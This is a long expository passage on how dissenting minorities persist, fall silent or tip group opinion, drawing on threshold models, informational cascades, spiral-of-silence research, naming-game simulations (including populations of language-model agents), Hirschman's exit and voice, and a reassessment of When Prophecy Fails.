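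In the blue-green experiment, confederates who said "blue" a third of the time had almost no effect. But in a 1974 experiment, Nemeth and two colleagues had confederates vary their answers with the brightness of the slide, for example calling bright slides green and dim ones green-blue. These confederates had more influence than others who said "green" every time. Confederates who gave the same two answers at random had no influence. Apparently participants wanted evidence of conviction, and a confederate could change an answer without losing their trust if the change had a visible reason.

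Gabriel Mugny found something similar with political messages on subjects such as ecology and military service. In some messages, the writers declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of extreme positions on every theme. In others, they were "rather" in favour on some themes. Participants judged both kinds of writer equally consistent, but the flexible ones usually had more direct influence. Both kinds generally had the same indirect influence. In a few other studies, a dogmatic minority pushed people away from its position. Mugny concluded that a minority should stay firm towards those in power but be more flexible with the public it hopes to win over.

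For a minority that is visibly losing members, a case Mugny's experiments did not cover, the timing of a concession may matter as much as its content. Four engineers might oppose a dam because it would block migrating fish. If they offer early to accept a design with a fish passage, they show what their objection was about and make it easier to agree with them. If two of them defect and the other two make the same offer the next day, their colleagues may reasonably take it as a sign that those two are about to give up.

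## How one dissenter's silence leads others to fall silent

When a minority loses a member, some of those who remain may also stop speaking. Most of Asch's subjects held firm until they lost their last ally, but they risked little by dissenting in his classroom. Someone who could lose a job or a circle of friends may want five or ten colleagues to speak first. If people differ in how many fellow dissenters they need, one person's silence can leave a second with too few, and the second's silence can then do the same to a third.

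Sociologists usually describe this with a model from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too, the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. A dissenter's threshold is the number of other people who must already be speaking before he or she will.

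### A chain of ten dissenters

Suppose ten employees privately oppose a plan. Person 0 has a threshold of 0 and will object whatever anyone else does, like the members of a committed minority in other models. Person 1 will object only if at least one other person does, Person 2 only if at least two others do, and so on up to Person 9. Person 0 speaks first, which prompts Person 1 to speak, and the two of them prompt Person 2. This continues until all ten are speaking. Each of them now sees nine others speaking, exactly as many as Person 9 needs.

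Then Person 1 takes a job elsewhere. Nine people are still speaking, but each sees only eight others.

| People speaking | Others each speaker sees | Who falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | Person 9 |
| 8 | 7 | Person 8 |
| 7 | 6 | Person 7 |
| 6 | 5 | Person 6 |
| 5 | 4 | Person 5 |
| 4 | 3 | Person 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Person 3 |
| 2 | 1 | Person 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody |

Only Person 0 still speaks up, even though the group has nine dissenters and none of them has changed their mind. The result would be the same if Person 1 had stayed at the company but stopped objecting.

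The number of people who fall silent depends on who leaves. If Person 5 had left instead, Persons 9, 8, 7 and 6 would have fallen silent and five people would have kept speaking. Losing Person 9 would have silenced nobody else, but everyone would have fallen silent if Person 0 had left.

One recruit with a threshold of 0 or 1 would restore the whole chain. The recruit would speak up alongside Person 0, those two would bring back Person 2, and the rest would follow in order up to Person 9. A recruit who needed two or more other speakers would see only Person 0 and stay quiet, even if strongly opposed to the plan.

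The group could also recover without recruiting anyone. If Person 9, the most timid member, became willing to speak with only one companion, all nine would speak again. If Person 2 made the same change, only two would speak, because Person 3 would still need a third companion. Changing Person 9's mind would therefore restore more speakers, though it is probably harder to do.

In Granovetter's own example, 100 people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differed by only one person.

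Evenly spaced thresholds make a group unusually fragile. The ten employees have an average threshold of 4.5. A group of ten with five thresholds of 4 and five of 5 has the same average, but once all ten were speaking, it could lose any four members without anyone else falling silent. However, nobody in that group would speak first. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among them.

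The number of rioters can also jump suddenly with more natural distributions of thresholds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds varied, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted, but when it was slightly above that value, nearly everyone did.

The table probably exaggerates how easily people fall silent, because in it they need as much company to keep speaking as they needed to start. Granovetter's basic model covers only people joining in, although he mentions that a "reverse bandwagon" could occur if some left. Someone who has already objected in public may have less to lose by continuing, or may feel committed. For example, students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment yielded much less often after writing down and signing their own answers.

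Losing a fellow dissenter can have a greater effect when that person is a friend. In one of Granovetter's calculations, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and someone who will join only once 50% have done so is still holding back. Twenty of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those have joined. If friends count double, he reacts as though 63 of 120 people, or 52.5%, were rioting, and he joins. By the same arithmetic, a close colleague's silence could affect a dissenter as much as the silence of two strangers.

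### Reputation and integrity

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran offered an account of where they come from. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, and argued that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. This is preference falsification. In his model, a person chooses between publicly supporting the government and publicly supporting the opposition, and compares two sums:

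value of opposing = F(S) + N(x)

value of supporting = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people the person expects to side publicly with the opposition. The person's private view, x, runs from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete opposition. F and f are the reputational rewards of joining each side, such as camaraderie and a sense of importance, and each grows with that side's expected support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as the person's public position gets closer to their private one. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people who falsify their preferences do not like doing it.

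Suppose that private views run from 0 (full support for the government) to 1 (full opposition), that each side's reputational reward equals its expected share of support, and that the reward for honesty equals the closeness of the public position to the private one. Someone with a private view of 0.9 who expects 5% of people to oppose the government gets 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 from opposing it and 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 from supporting it, so this person publicly supports a government they dislike. If the expected share rises to 20%, opposing is worth 1.1 and supporting 0.9, so the person switches to opposition. The threshold for switching is 10% for this person and 40% for a milder opponent with a private view of 0.6.

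Thresholds also depend on what people have to lose. If honesty matters only half as much relative to reputation, the threshold of the firm opponent in this example rises from 10% to 30%. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers with the same grievances. An employer can therefore silence dissenters without persuading any of them. If a new penalty raised each of the ten employees' thresholds by one, even Person 0 would no longer speak unless someone else did, and all ten would fall silent.

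Two of Kuran's assumptions fit a nation better than a small group. Everyone in his model must publicly take a side, but people in a meeting can often say nothing. Silence is easier than praising a plan they dislike, so they may stop objecting well before they would endorse it. Kuran also assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, which makes sense for one citizen among millions but not for one of ten committee members. A review chapter, *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009), notes that people also judge a cause's chances by how many others take part. Some dissenters may therefore go quiet because objecting has begun to look pointless, even if nobody would punish them.

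### Following others because they may know better

The ten employees still trust their own judgement when they fall silent. Economists call a chain like this, driven by the social consequences of disagreeing, a reputational cascade. In an informational cascade, by contrast, people set aside their own evidence because other people's choices seem to be better evidence. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee described how this could happen, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper.

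Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b"s. The researchers picked an urn at random without telling the students which. Each student in turn drew a ball privately, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it came from. The researchers paid those who guessed correctly.

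Suppose the first two students both guess the "a" urn. The third can infer that each of them probably drew an "a". If the third student draws a "b", the evidence is two to one in favour of the "a" urn, so the best guess is still "a". The fourth student can't learn from this guess what the third one drew, so the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. When the first two students follow their own draws and agree, they are both wrong one time in five. In those cases the twentieth student will be wrong too, even if most of the 18 later draws were "b"s.

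Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, were less convinced that people followed because it was rational. In their experiment, a simple rule of following one's own signal explained the choices much better than rational updating did. This is encouraging for dissent, since it suggests that people give up their own evidence less readily than the theory predicts.

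Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, as some real proceedings do. They observed substantial cascades in that version too. But when agreement is rewarded, someone who goes along with the others may be learning from them or just collecting the reward. The same ambiguity affects the FDA panels that voted one member at a time.

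The two kinds of cascade need different remedies. A secret ballot would reveal all nine remaining dissenters at the company, but it would not help much in an informational cascade, where people's public guesses are already honest. Having everyone write down their evidence before hearing any guesses would help more. New public evidence can also stop an informational cascade, however many people have joined it. If someone showed the whole room a "b" drawn from the urn, the next student to draw a "b" would have two "b"s to weigh against the two "a"s inferred from the first guesses, and no reason to follow the crowd. Showing the ten employees more evidence against the plan would do less, because they already oppose it.

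### Why minority opinions come more slowly

People may hold back a minority opinion even when nobody is likely to punish them for it. In 2003 the psychologist John Bassili reported five studies in which people with a minority opinion took longer to express it than people with the majority opinion. The gap grew with the size of the majority. He called this the minority slowness effect and attributed it to an automatic inhibition about departing from what most people think. According to the abstract reproduced by Social Media Today, the effect was not linked to how strongly people held their attitudes.

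Michael Huge and Carroll Glynn replicated the finding in 2013 by asking people whether they liked or disliked pictures of political and non-political objects. Another replication, *Hesitation in communication*, asked people whether a remark was direct or indirect. People with the minority interpretation took longer to answer, but the difference disappeared when the researchers deprived participants of mental resources. If hesitation takes mental effort, it may be less automatic than Bassili thought.

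Minority answers may also be slower and less confident for reasons unrelated to social influence. Koriat et al. (2016) propose that people answer a question by recalling a few considerations, one at a time, and stop early if several in a row favour the same answer. Suppose four fifths of the considerations that most people know favour "yes". The first three will all favour "yes" about 51% of the time and all favour "no" less than 1% of the time. People who end up answering "no" will usually have recalled a mixture first, which takes longer and leaves them less sure. In a computer simulation based on this idea, minority answers were slower and less consistent, although the simulation included no social influence.

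Koriat et al. also found that people give minority answers more slowly where social pressure seems unlikely. Their participants, working alone, judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Across eight experiments, including Huge and Glynn's, minority answers were slower by 0.41 standard deviations on average. The gap was about 0.74 seconds on socially neutral tasks and 0.46 seconds on tasks about attitudes, beliefs and preferences. If fear of disagreement were the main cause, one would expect a larger gap on the second group of tasks. When people answered the same question several times, they were slower to give the answer they themselves gave less often.

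Two later experiments tried to separate the social and internal causes. In the first, Koriat et al. (2018) asked 100 students to predict the majority's opinion, then told them the true majority opinion on half the questions before asking for their own opinion. Students were more confident when they agreed with the majority, by 15 points out of 100 if they had been told its opinion and by 11 if they had not. Being told the majority opinion did not make them answer significantly faster. In the second, 64 students saw false percentages that sometimes made the majority view look like the minority one. They were still more confident when they gave the real majority's answer.

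These results suggest that most of the hesitation comes from how people form answers, but they do not rule out some effect of social pressure. The students in the first experiment predicted the majority's opinion correctly about four times in five, so they may have felt some pressure even when nobody told them what that opinion was. *Experimental evidence for minorities' hesitancy in reporting their opinions* (2014) reports that people answered more slowly when led to believe they were in a minority, at least if they had just written about feeling too different from others. The effect was weaker among people with a strong need to be unique. Bassili's finding is therefore weak evidence that minorities censor themselves, and people in the minority still gave their opinions after a delay of less than a second.

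### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who feel outnumbered speak less, which makes their side look smaller and so discourages others who share their view. She called this the spiral of silence. It resembles the chain of ten employees, but on the scale of a whole country.

A 1997 meta-analysis by Glynn and two colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. A larger meta-analysis, *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. If half of all people felt supported and half spoke up, that would mean 55% of those who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of the others. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

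The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which touch their own lives. On the same assumptions, that would correspond to 67% against 33%. This matters for small dissenting groups because their members often have to disagree with people they know and will see again.

These correlations do not prove that feeling outnumbered causes silence. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so a confident person may speak more and also overestimate the support for their views. Koriat et al. (2018) add that opinion could drift towards the majority even without social pressure, because people are usually more confident in majority views and confident people tend to dominate joint decisions.

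A recent experiment comes closer to showing silence in a real conversation. Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior* describes students who talked for three minutes about a proposed plant-based food policy with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Students with the minority view held back when the partner sided with the majority and, to a lesser extent, when the partner agreed with them, apparently because they still had in mind what the rest of the university thought.

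There is less evidence that silence leads to more silence over time. Matthes, in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have tested this. He surveyed people about unemployment three times and found support for a link between changes in the perceived climate of opinion and changes in how readily people spoke. But a survey like this cannot show whether one person's silence caused another's. A small average correlation also doesn't rule out long chains of people falling silent, because a chain depends on how thresholds are distributed within a particular group.

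### When a chain runs the other way

The same process can bring hidden dissent into the open. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first, although many people would like to. If they come to expect that more than 20% will side with the opposition, those who dislike the government most will join first, and others will follow until everyone has joined. If they expect less than 20%, the opposition shrinks to nothing. Open letters may work similarly, since each signature makes the next one safer. The letter that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 may have grown partly for this reason.

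Kuran's main historical case was the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

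Afterwards, the revolution seemed inevitable. Kuran explains that people who had hidden their grievances could now reveal them, which gave historians plenty of evidence for almost any theory of why the regime fell. But people can falsify their preferences in favour of a rebellion as well as a government. Many of the Shah's supporters had changed sides as he weakened, so fewer people had sincerely opposed him than the size of the crowds suggested.

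Knowing how unhappy people are does not make such events much easier to predict. Kuran cites research that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagined a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would have exactly one such person but nobody ready to be second. About half the crowds would produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city could produce a large riot.

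A collapse into silence is just as hard to foresee. It was clear only in hindsight that the ten employees began to fall silent when Person 1 left. While all ten were speaking, nothing in their behaviour distinguished Person 1 from Person 9, whose departure would have silenced nobody else. The order in which they had first spoken up would have been a better guide.

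## Whether dissent needs a minimum number of people

Even if all ten employees kept objecting, they might be too few to change anyone else's mind. Physicists and sociologists have built models to find out how many people it takes. Most of the models include a committed minority, whose members keep promoting their view and never change it. Some researchers call these people zealots.

### The naming game

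Many of the models are versions of the naming game, in which people come to agree on a word or an opinion by talking in pairs. The binary version has two opinions, A and B, and each person holds one or both. A conversation goes like this:

1. A random person speaks to another random person.
2. The speaker voices an opinion. A speaker who holds both picks one at random.
3. If the listener holds only the other opinion, the listener adds the new one and now holds both.
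4. If the listener already holds the voiced opinion, both people keep it and drop the other.

Committed people speak like everyone else but never add or drop an opinion.

Someone who holds B needs at least two conversations to end up with only A, because the first adds A and the second removes B. If the second conversation is with someone who says B, the person goes back to holding only B. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, contrasts this with simple copying models, where one conversation can be enough.

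Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, gave everyone opinion B except for a committed minority that promoted A. They then calculated how long the minority would take to convert everybody. The answer changed abruptly when the minority made up 9.79% of the population:

above the threshold: time grows like ln N

below the threshold: time grows like e^(αN)

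Here N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, and α is a positive number that shrinks as the minority gets closer to the threshold. Time is in rounds of N conversations, so each person takes part in about two per round. Above the threshold, a population of a million takes only about twice as long to convert as a population of a thousand. Below it, doubling the population roughly squares the number of rounds. If 100 people took 1,000 rounds, 200 people would take about a million.

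A minority just below the threshold still has some effect. By Xie and colleagues' figures, about 65% of the population would still hold only B, 16% would hold both opinions, and 10% would have joined the committed 10% in holding only A. Most people who hear A then hear B again before they can settle on A. But people who hold both opinions also voice A half the time, so each new one makes the next a little more likely. Above the threshold, this feedback is strong enough to convert the whole population to A.

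### How the rules move the threshold

In the hearer-only game, only the listener's opinions can change. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that this lowers the threshold to 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2%. The likely reason is that undecided people can no longer return to the majority view by voicing it to someone who agrees.

They also let some people speak much more often than others. This made no difference when the committed people were chosen at random, but when they were the most active speakers, the threshold fell to between 0.1% and 0.2%. In a population of 10,000, that is 10 to 20 people instead of about 720. A minority that loses its most talkative members may therefore lose influence far out of proportion to the number of people lost.

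Even one person can be enough under some rules. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, simulated 327 people trying to agree on a name through group conversations, using records of who met whom at a French high school. In one version, groups that could have settled on a single name did so only about a third of the time, and one committed person converted everyone in about 95% of the simulations. When groups always settled, a lone committed person failed. People who are slow to settle remember both names for longer and keep repeating the new one, which helps the minority.

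### The size needed to survive

A committed minority must reach these thresholds to win, but in the models it survives at any size because its members never change their minds. Baronchelli explains that when the naming game has no committed people, the bigger side always wins in a large population, so a minority of persuadable people disappears.

Colaiori and Castellano (2018), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, studied whether dissent survives in a broader family of models. In their models, the zealots promote the view that may become the consensus, and the dissenters are ordinary people who can change their minds. Dissent always disappears if there are enough zealots. When there are few, the outcome depends mainly on what tends to happen when two opponents talk.

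| Average result when opponents talk | What dissenters need when zealots are few |
|---|---|
| More undecided people, and no gain for either side | A critical mass at the start |
| A small gain for the dissenters | A critical mass, or just a few people if zealots are very rare |
| A large gain for the dissenters | No minimum number |
| A gain for the zealots' view | Nothing helps, and dissent dies out |

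In the first regime, the consensus lasts even if all the zealots later leave, whereas in the third, dissent returns as soon as the zealots' share falls below the threshold. When a company replaces a domineering manager, employees might therefore raise new objections or none, depending on how persuasive the dissenters' case is in ordinary conversation.

### An experiment with a tipping point

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 participants online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a participant and a random partner saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and earned nothing for agreeing as a group, but every group soon settled on one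 name.

Confederates then began typing a different name and never gave in. In the five groups where they made up less than 25%, the largest minority being 21%, they failed. A few participants tried the new name but eventually went back, and on average only 6% were using it in the final round. In the other five groups, minorities of 25% to 31% all won over more than half of the participants, and those of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

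Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 24% from a model in which people choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 or so interactions. The experiment's results fit this prediction, but they cannot locate the threshold exactly because there were only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal. They calculate in the supplementary materials to their 2018 paper that the threshold would be just over 10% if people remembered only four interactions and 40% if they remembered 100. It would be below 10% if people liked the new option twice as much as the old one.

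The participants also had no reason to care which name the group adopted, because they wanted to match their partners and no name was more correct than another. Moscovici's consistent confederates made up a third of each group, well above 25%, but rarely won agreement from participants who could see that the slides were blue. Most dissenters are more like Moscovici's confederates, because they want to change what people believe and not just which of two equally good names people use.

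### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeated these experiments with AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They ran the naming game in populations of 24 or 48 agents, all using the same language model. The agents chose between two letters, scored points for matching their partners, and had a record of their last few rounds. Once a population had settled on one letter, committed agents began to push the other.

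The share of committed agents needed to replace the first letter ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the language model and on which letter came first. Below the threshold, the populations settled into a mixed state. In populations using one of the models, the weaker letter gave way to the stronger one without any committed agents.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry between words for emotions. In one case, 3% of agents could move a population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Sometimes a smaller minority could succeed by promoting a third word and then the target, although fewer than 10% of these two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct one.

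The committed agents' position in the network matters too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using choice patterns extracted from four language models. On a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones, and 35% when they held the least connected. If people behave similarly, a minority could lose most of its chance of winning when just a few of its best-connected members leave.

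### Members who give up

In all these experiments and most of the models, the committed minority never loses a member. Real dissenters change sides, leave or get tired, which is the main reason to be careful about applying the results to a shrinking minority.

Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, relaxed the assumption. In their version, committed people become ordinary ones after hearing the opposing opinion w times in a row. They found that the threshold is approximately

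0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^w

If minority members give up after ten opposing opinions in a row, the threshold is about 14%. If they give up after five, it is about 21%. When commitment is weak and the minority is below the threshold, the majority view takes over completely.

Shrinkage can also make further shrinkage more likely in this model. Suppose everyone outside the minority holds the majority view. A member of a 15% minority who listens to ten random people then has about a 20% chance of hearing only opposition, compared with 35% for a member of a 10% minority.

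Now suppose that a company of 1,000 people has 150 dissenters, and that each year a tenth of those who remain join the majority.

| Years passed | Dissenters | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 135 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 122 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 109 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 98 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 89 | 8.9% |

The minority falls below 10% in the fourth year and below Xie and colleagues' exact figure of 9.79% in the fifth. If dissenters left the company instead and nobody replaced them, the remaining dissenters would still make up 10.4% of it after four years, because the company would have shrunk too. If they also gave up after ten opposing opinions in a row, the threshold would be nearly 14%, and the minority would drop below it in the first year.

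Whether this matters depends on how often people talk. Solving Xie and colleagues' equations for a steady 15% minority in a population of 1,000 shows that nearly everyone converts within about 25 rounds, or 50 conversations each. If employees discussed the issue every week, the dissenters would win in about a year, before losing many members. Losing members afterwards would not reverse this, since nobody would be left to argue for the old view. But if employees discussed it only two or three times a year, they would have had about ten conversations each after four years. Most would still hold the majority view, and many who had begun to waver would then return to it.

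A real dispute can also help test the model. If 15% of a company has argued openly and often for three years without winning many people over, the threshold there is probably above 15%, or there may be no threshold. In either case, the dissenters never had a good chance of succeeding, even before they fell below 10%.

### Why no percentage fits every group

Real-world estimates of the minimum vary as widely as those from models. Ashery and colleagues cite research that found 30% to 40% of people were needed to change gender conventions in corporate leadership, and other research in which as few as 0.3% changed a language or a social norm. These studies measured different things, so averaging their results would not produce a useful rule.

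Percentage thresholds make even less sense in a small committee. With eight members, one dissenter is 12.5% and two are 25%, so nobody can test whether 10% or 20% would be enough. The sharp difference between fast and extremely slow conversion also appears only in large populations. Among eight people, a few chance conversations could decide the outcome.

Companies are large enough for percentages to be meaningful, but their employees do not have equal influence, as speakers in the basic naming game do. A chief executive can end a discussion or decide who hears it. A long-standing practice may also be harder to change than a new one, as Centola and colleagues' calculations about memory suggest. If a decision must be unanimous, one dissenter can block it without persuading anyone.

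## Who leaves first and how that changes those who remain

Two minorities of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they argue, depending on which members they have lost. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by staying to argue for change (voice). He worried that the people who leave first are often the ones who would have done most to improve the organisation.

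Nigeria's railway was one of Hirschman's main examples. Trucks had begun competing with it for long-distance freight, which should have pushed it to improve, but its service stayed poor. Hirschman argued that the customers who suffered most from bad service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to care about the lost business. He thought state schools could decline in a similar way. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the head teacher hears fewer complaints.

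A simple rule shows why these parents go first. A parent leaves if

quality gap × value of each point of quality > cost of leaving + loyalty

Suppose a state school's quality falls from 7 to 5 out of 10, while a private school rated 8 charges $6,000. To a parent who values each point at $2,500, moving was worth $2,500 before the decline and is worth $7,500 after it, so that parent leaves. A parent who values each point at $1,000 stays, because moving is worth only $3,000 even after the decline. If there were no better school to move to, both would stay, and the more demanding parent would probably be the one to complain.

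Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that keeps people in an organisation they would otherwise leave. If the demanding parent's attachment to the school is worth $2,000, the cost of leaving rises to $8,000, and the parent stays to argue. The political theorist Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", because Hirschman could use it to account for almost any outcome. The objection applies to this example too, since a large enough figure for loyalty would explain why anyone stayed.

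Some evidence suggests that people speak up more when they can't easily leave. Hirschman (1980), in an essay with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes a 1966 survey of residents of Columbus, Ohio. Housing segregation made it harder for Black residents to move, and they were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action. He also cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, in which provinces with little emigration had more labour militancy and a higher socialist vote. But the study attributed both patterns largely to differences in land tenure and farming, so emigration may not explain why the other provinces had less militancy and fewer socialist votes.

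### The threat to leave

Hirschman recognised that the possibility of leaving can also make voice more powerful. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) reviews a formal model by William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder in which a government listens only to citizens whom it needs and who could realistically leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because it could have taken its money abroad.

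A dissenter with rare skills and another job offer may have similar power, but only before they leave and only if the organisation wants to keep them. Some leaders are happy to see their critics go. Hirschman thought Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of discontented Cubans emigrate partly to avoid policing them.

Schoppa argues that the model leaves out another source of power. People with no way out have more reason to organise, and a government can learn from their protests how its policies affect them. He therefore expects organisations to respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard to be a credible threat, but people who could leave if things got bad enough may not bother to organise. The argument is theoretical, and Schoppa calls for experiments to test it.

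Barry also pointed out that people can complain and leave at the same time. Some AI company staff and advisory board members have done this by resigning publicly. A public resignation may get more attention than years of internal memos, but the dissenters who stay lose a colleague who could have objected to the next decision.

### When the doubters leave first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, seemed to argue the opposite in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. He suggested that when a prophecy fails or a scandal discredits a leader, a group's more sceptical members leave first, and the group becomes more fanatical without their restraint. He compared this to the way physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

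One of his examples was the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. When her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became known, many members followed Branden into a less rigid version of her philosophy, while those who believed in her most stayed. Another was a mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, after which the list moved well to the left. Both examples are one person's impressions, without any measure of members' views before and after.

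Hirschman and Yudkowsky can both be right, because dissenters can leave the organization or give up their dissent. Suppose some engineers at a company oppose a product launch. If the company keeps ignoring them, those who feel most strongly may resign, leaving the milder opponents behind. But if the opponents predict a disaster and it doesn't happen, the less certain ones may stay at the company and drop their opposition, leaving fewer opponents who are firmer on average. Some of the losses in the second case are probably healthy, since a failed prediction is a good reason to reconsider.

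In his 2008 normative conflict model, Dominic Packer proposed that people who identify strongly with a group will dissent when they think one of its norms is harming it, whereas those with weaker ties are more likely to disengage. In experiments that he and Alison Chasteen reported in 2010, students who identified strongly with their group were more willing to voice disagreement after considering how a norm harmed the group than after considering how it harmed individuals. The experiments did not track who later left. Still, if Packer is right, a manager who treats critics as disloyal may drive out some of the organisation's most committed members. Committed dissenters may also leave because years of unsuccessful opposition can exhaust them.

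### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical group, eight residents oppose a new road. On a scale from 0 (no objection) to 10 (no road under any conditions), four moderates are at 4 and four firm opponents are at 8. The group's official position is the average, 6, and members quit if it is more than 2.5 points from their own view. At first everyone is 2 points away, so everyone stays.

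Then two people move to another town.

| Who moves away | New average | Who quits next | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderates | 6.67 | The other two moderates, now 2.67 points away | 8 |
| Two firm opponents | 5.33 | The other two firm opponents, now 2.67 points away | 4 |

The group ends up with four members either way, and none of them has changed their mind, but to an outsider the residents would seem to have become either radical or timid.

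Who leaves first often depends on the dispute. A failed prediction or an extreme statement by the leader tends to drive out moderates, while a compromise with the other side tends to drive out the firmest members. How much people care, how attached they are to the group and whether they have somewhere better to go also affect who leaves first. A shrinking group therefore does not always become more extreme.

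Yudkowsky advised groups not to expel anyone until well after it seems justified, because once the outliers have gone, somebody else becomes the odd one out. He also thought an articulate troublemaker could make milder disagreement look reasonable. This fits Asch's finding that even a plainly wrong dissenter helped others resist the majority. But Yudkowsky admitted that his theory of moderating online discussions might not have worked very well in practice, and he thought technical groups had to exclude some people to get anything done.

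### *When Prophecy Fails* re-examined

For decades, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was the best-known evidence that a group can become more committed after a failure. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. When nothing happened, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, though they had done little of this before. The psychologists explained this through what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, arguing that people who had sacrificed a great deal for a belief found it too painful to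 admit that it was wrong.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that much of this account is false. The group had sought converts for months before the flood was due, through magazine articles, letters and talks with local teenagers. On 18 December, Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". After the flood failed to come, the group dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Neither the prediction nor the message that explained its failure appears in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

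The researchers also helped to create the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, one of her most important followers, went after him. Riecken asked him for help with his doubts, and Laughead gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

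Kelly has stronger evidence about what the group did than about what each member privately believed. Some members kept believing for at least a few days. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, and both, like Martin, continued to believe in messages from extraterrestrials. The real names of most other members are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether they changed their minds or just stopped meeting.

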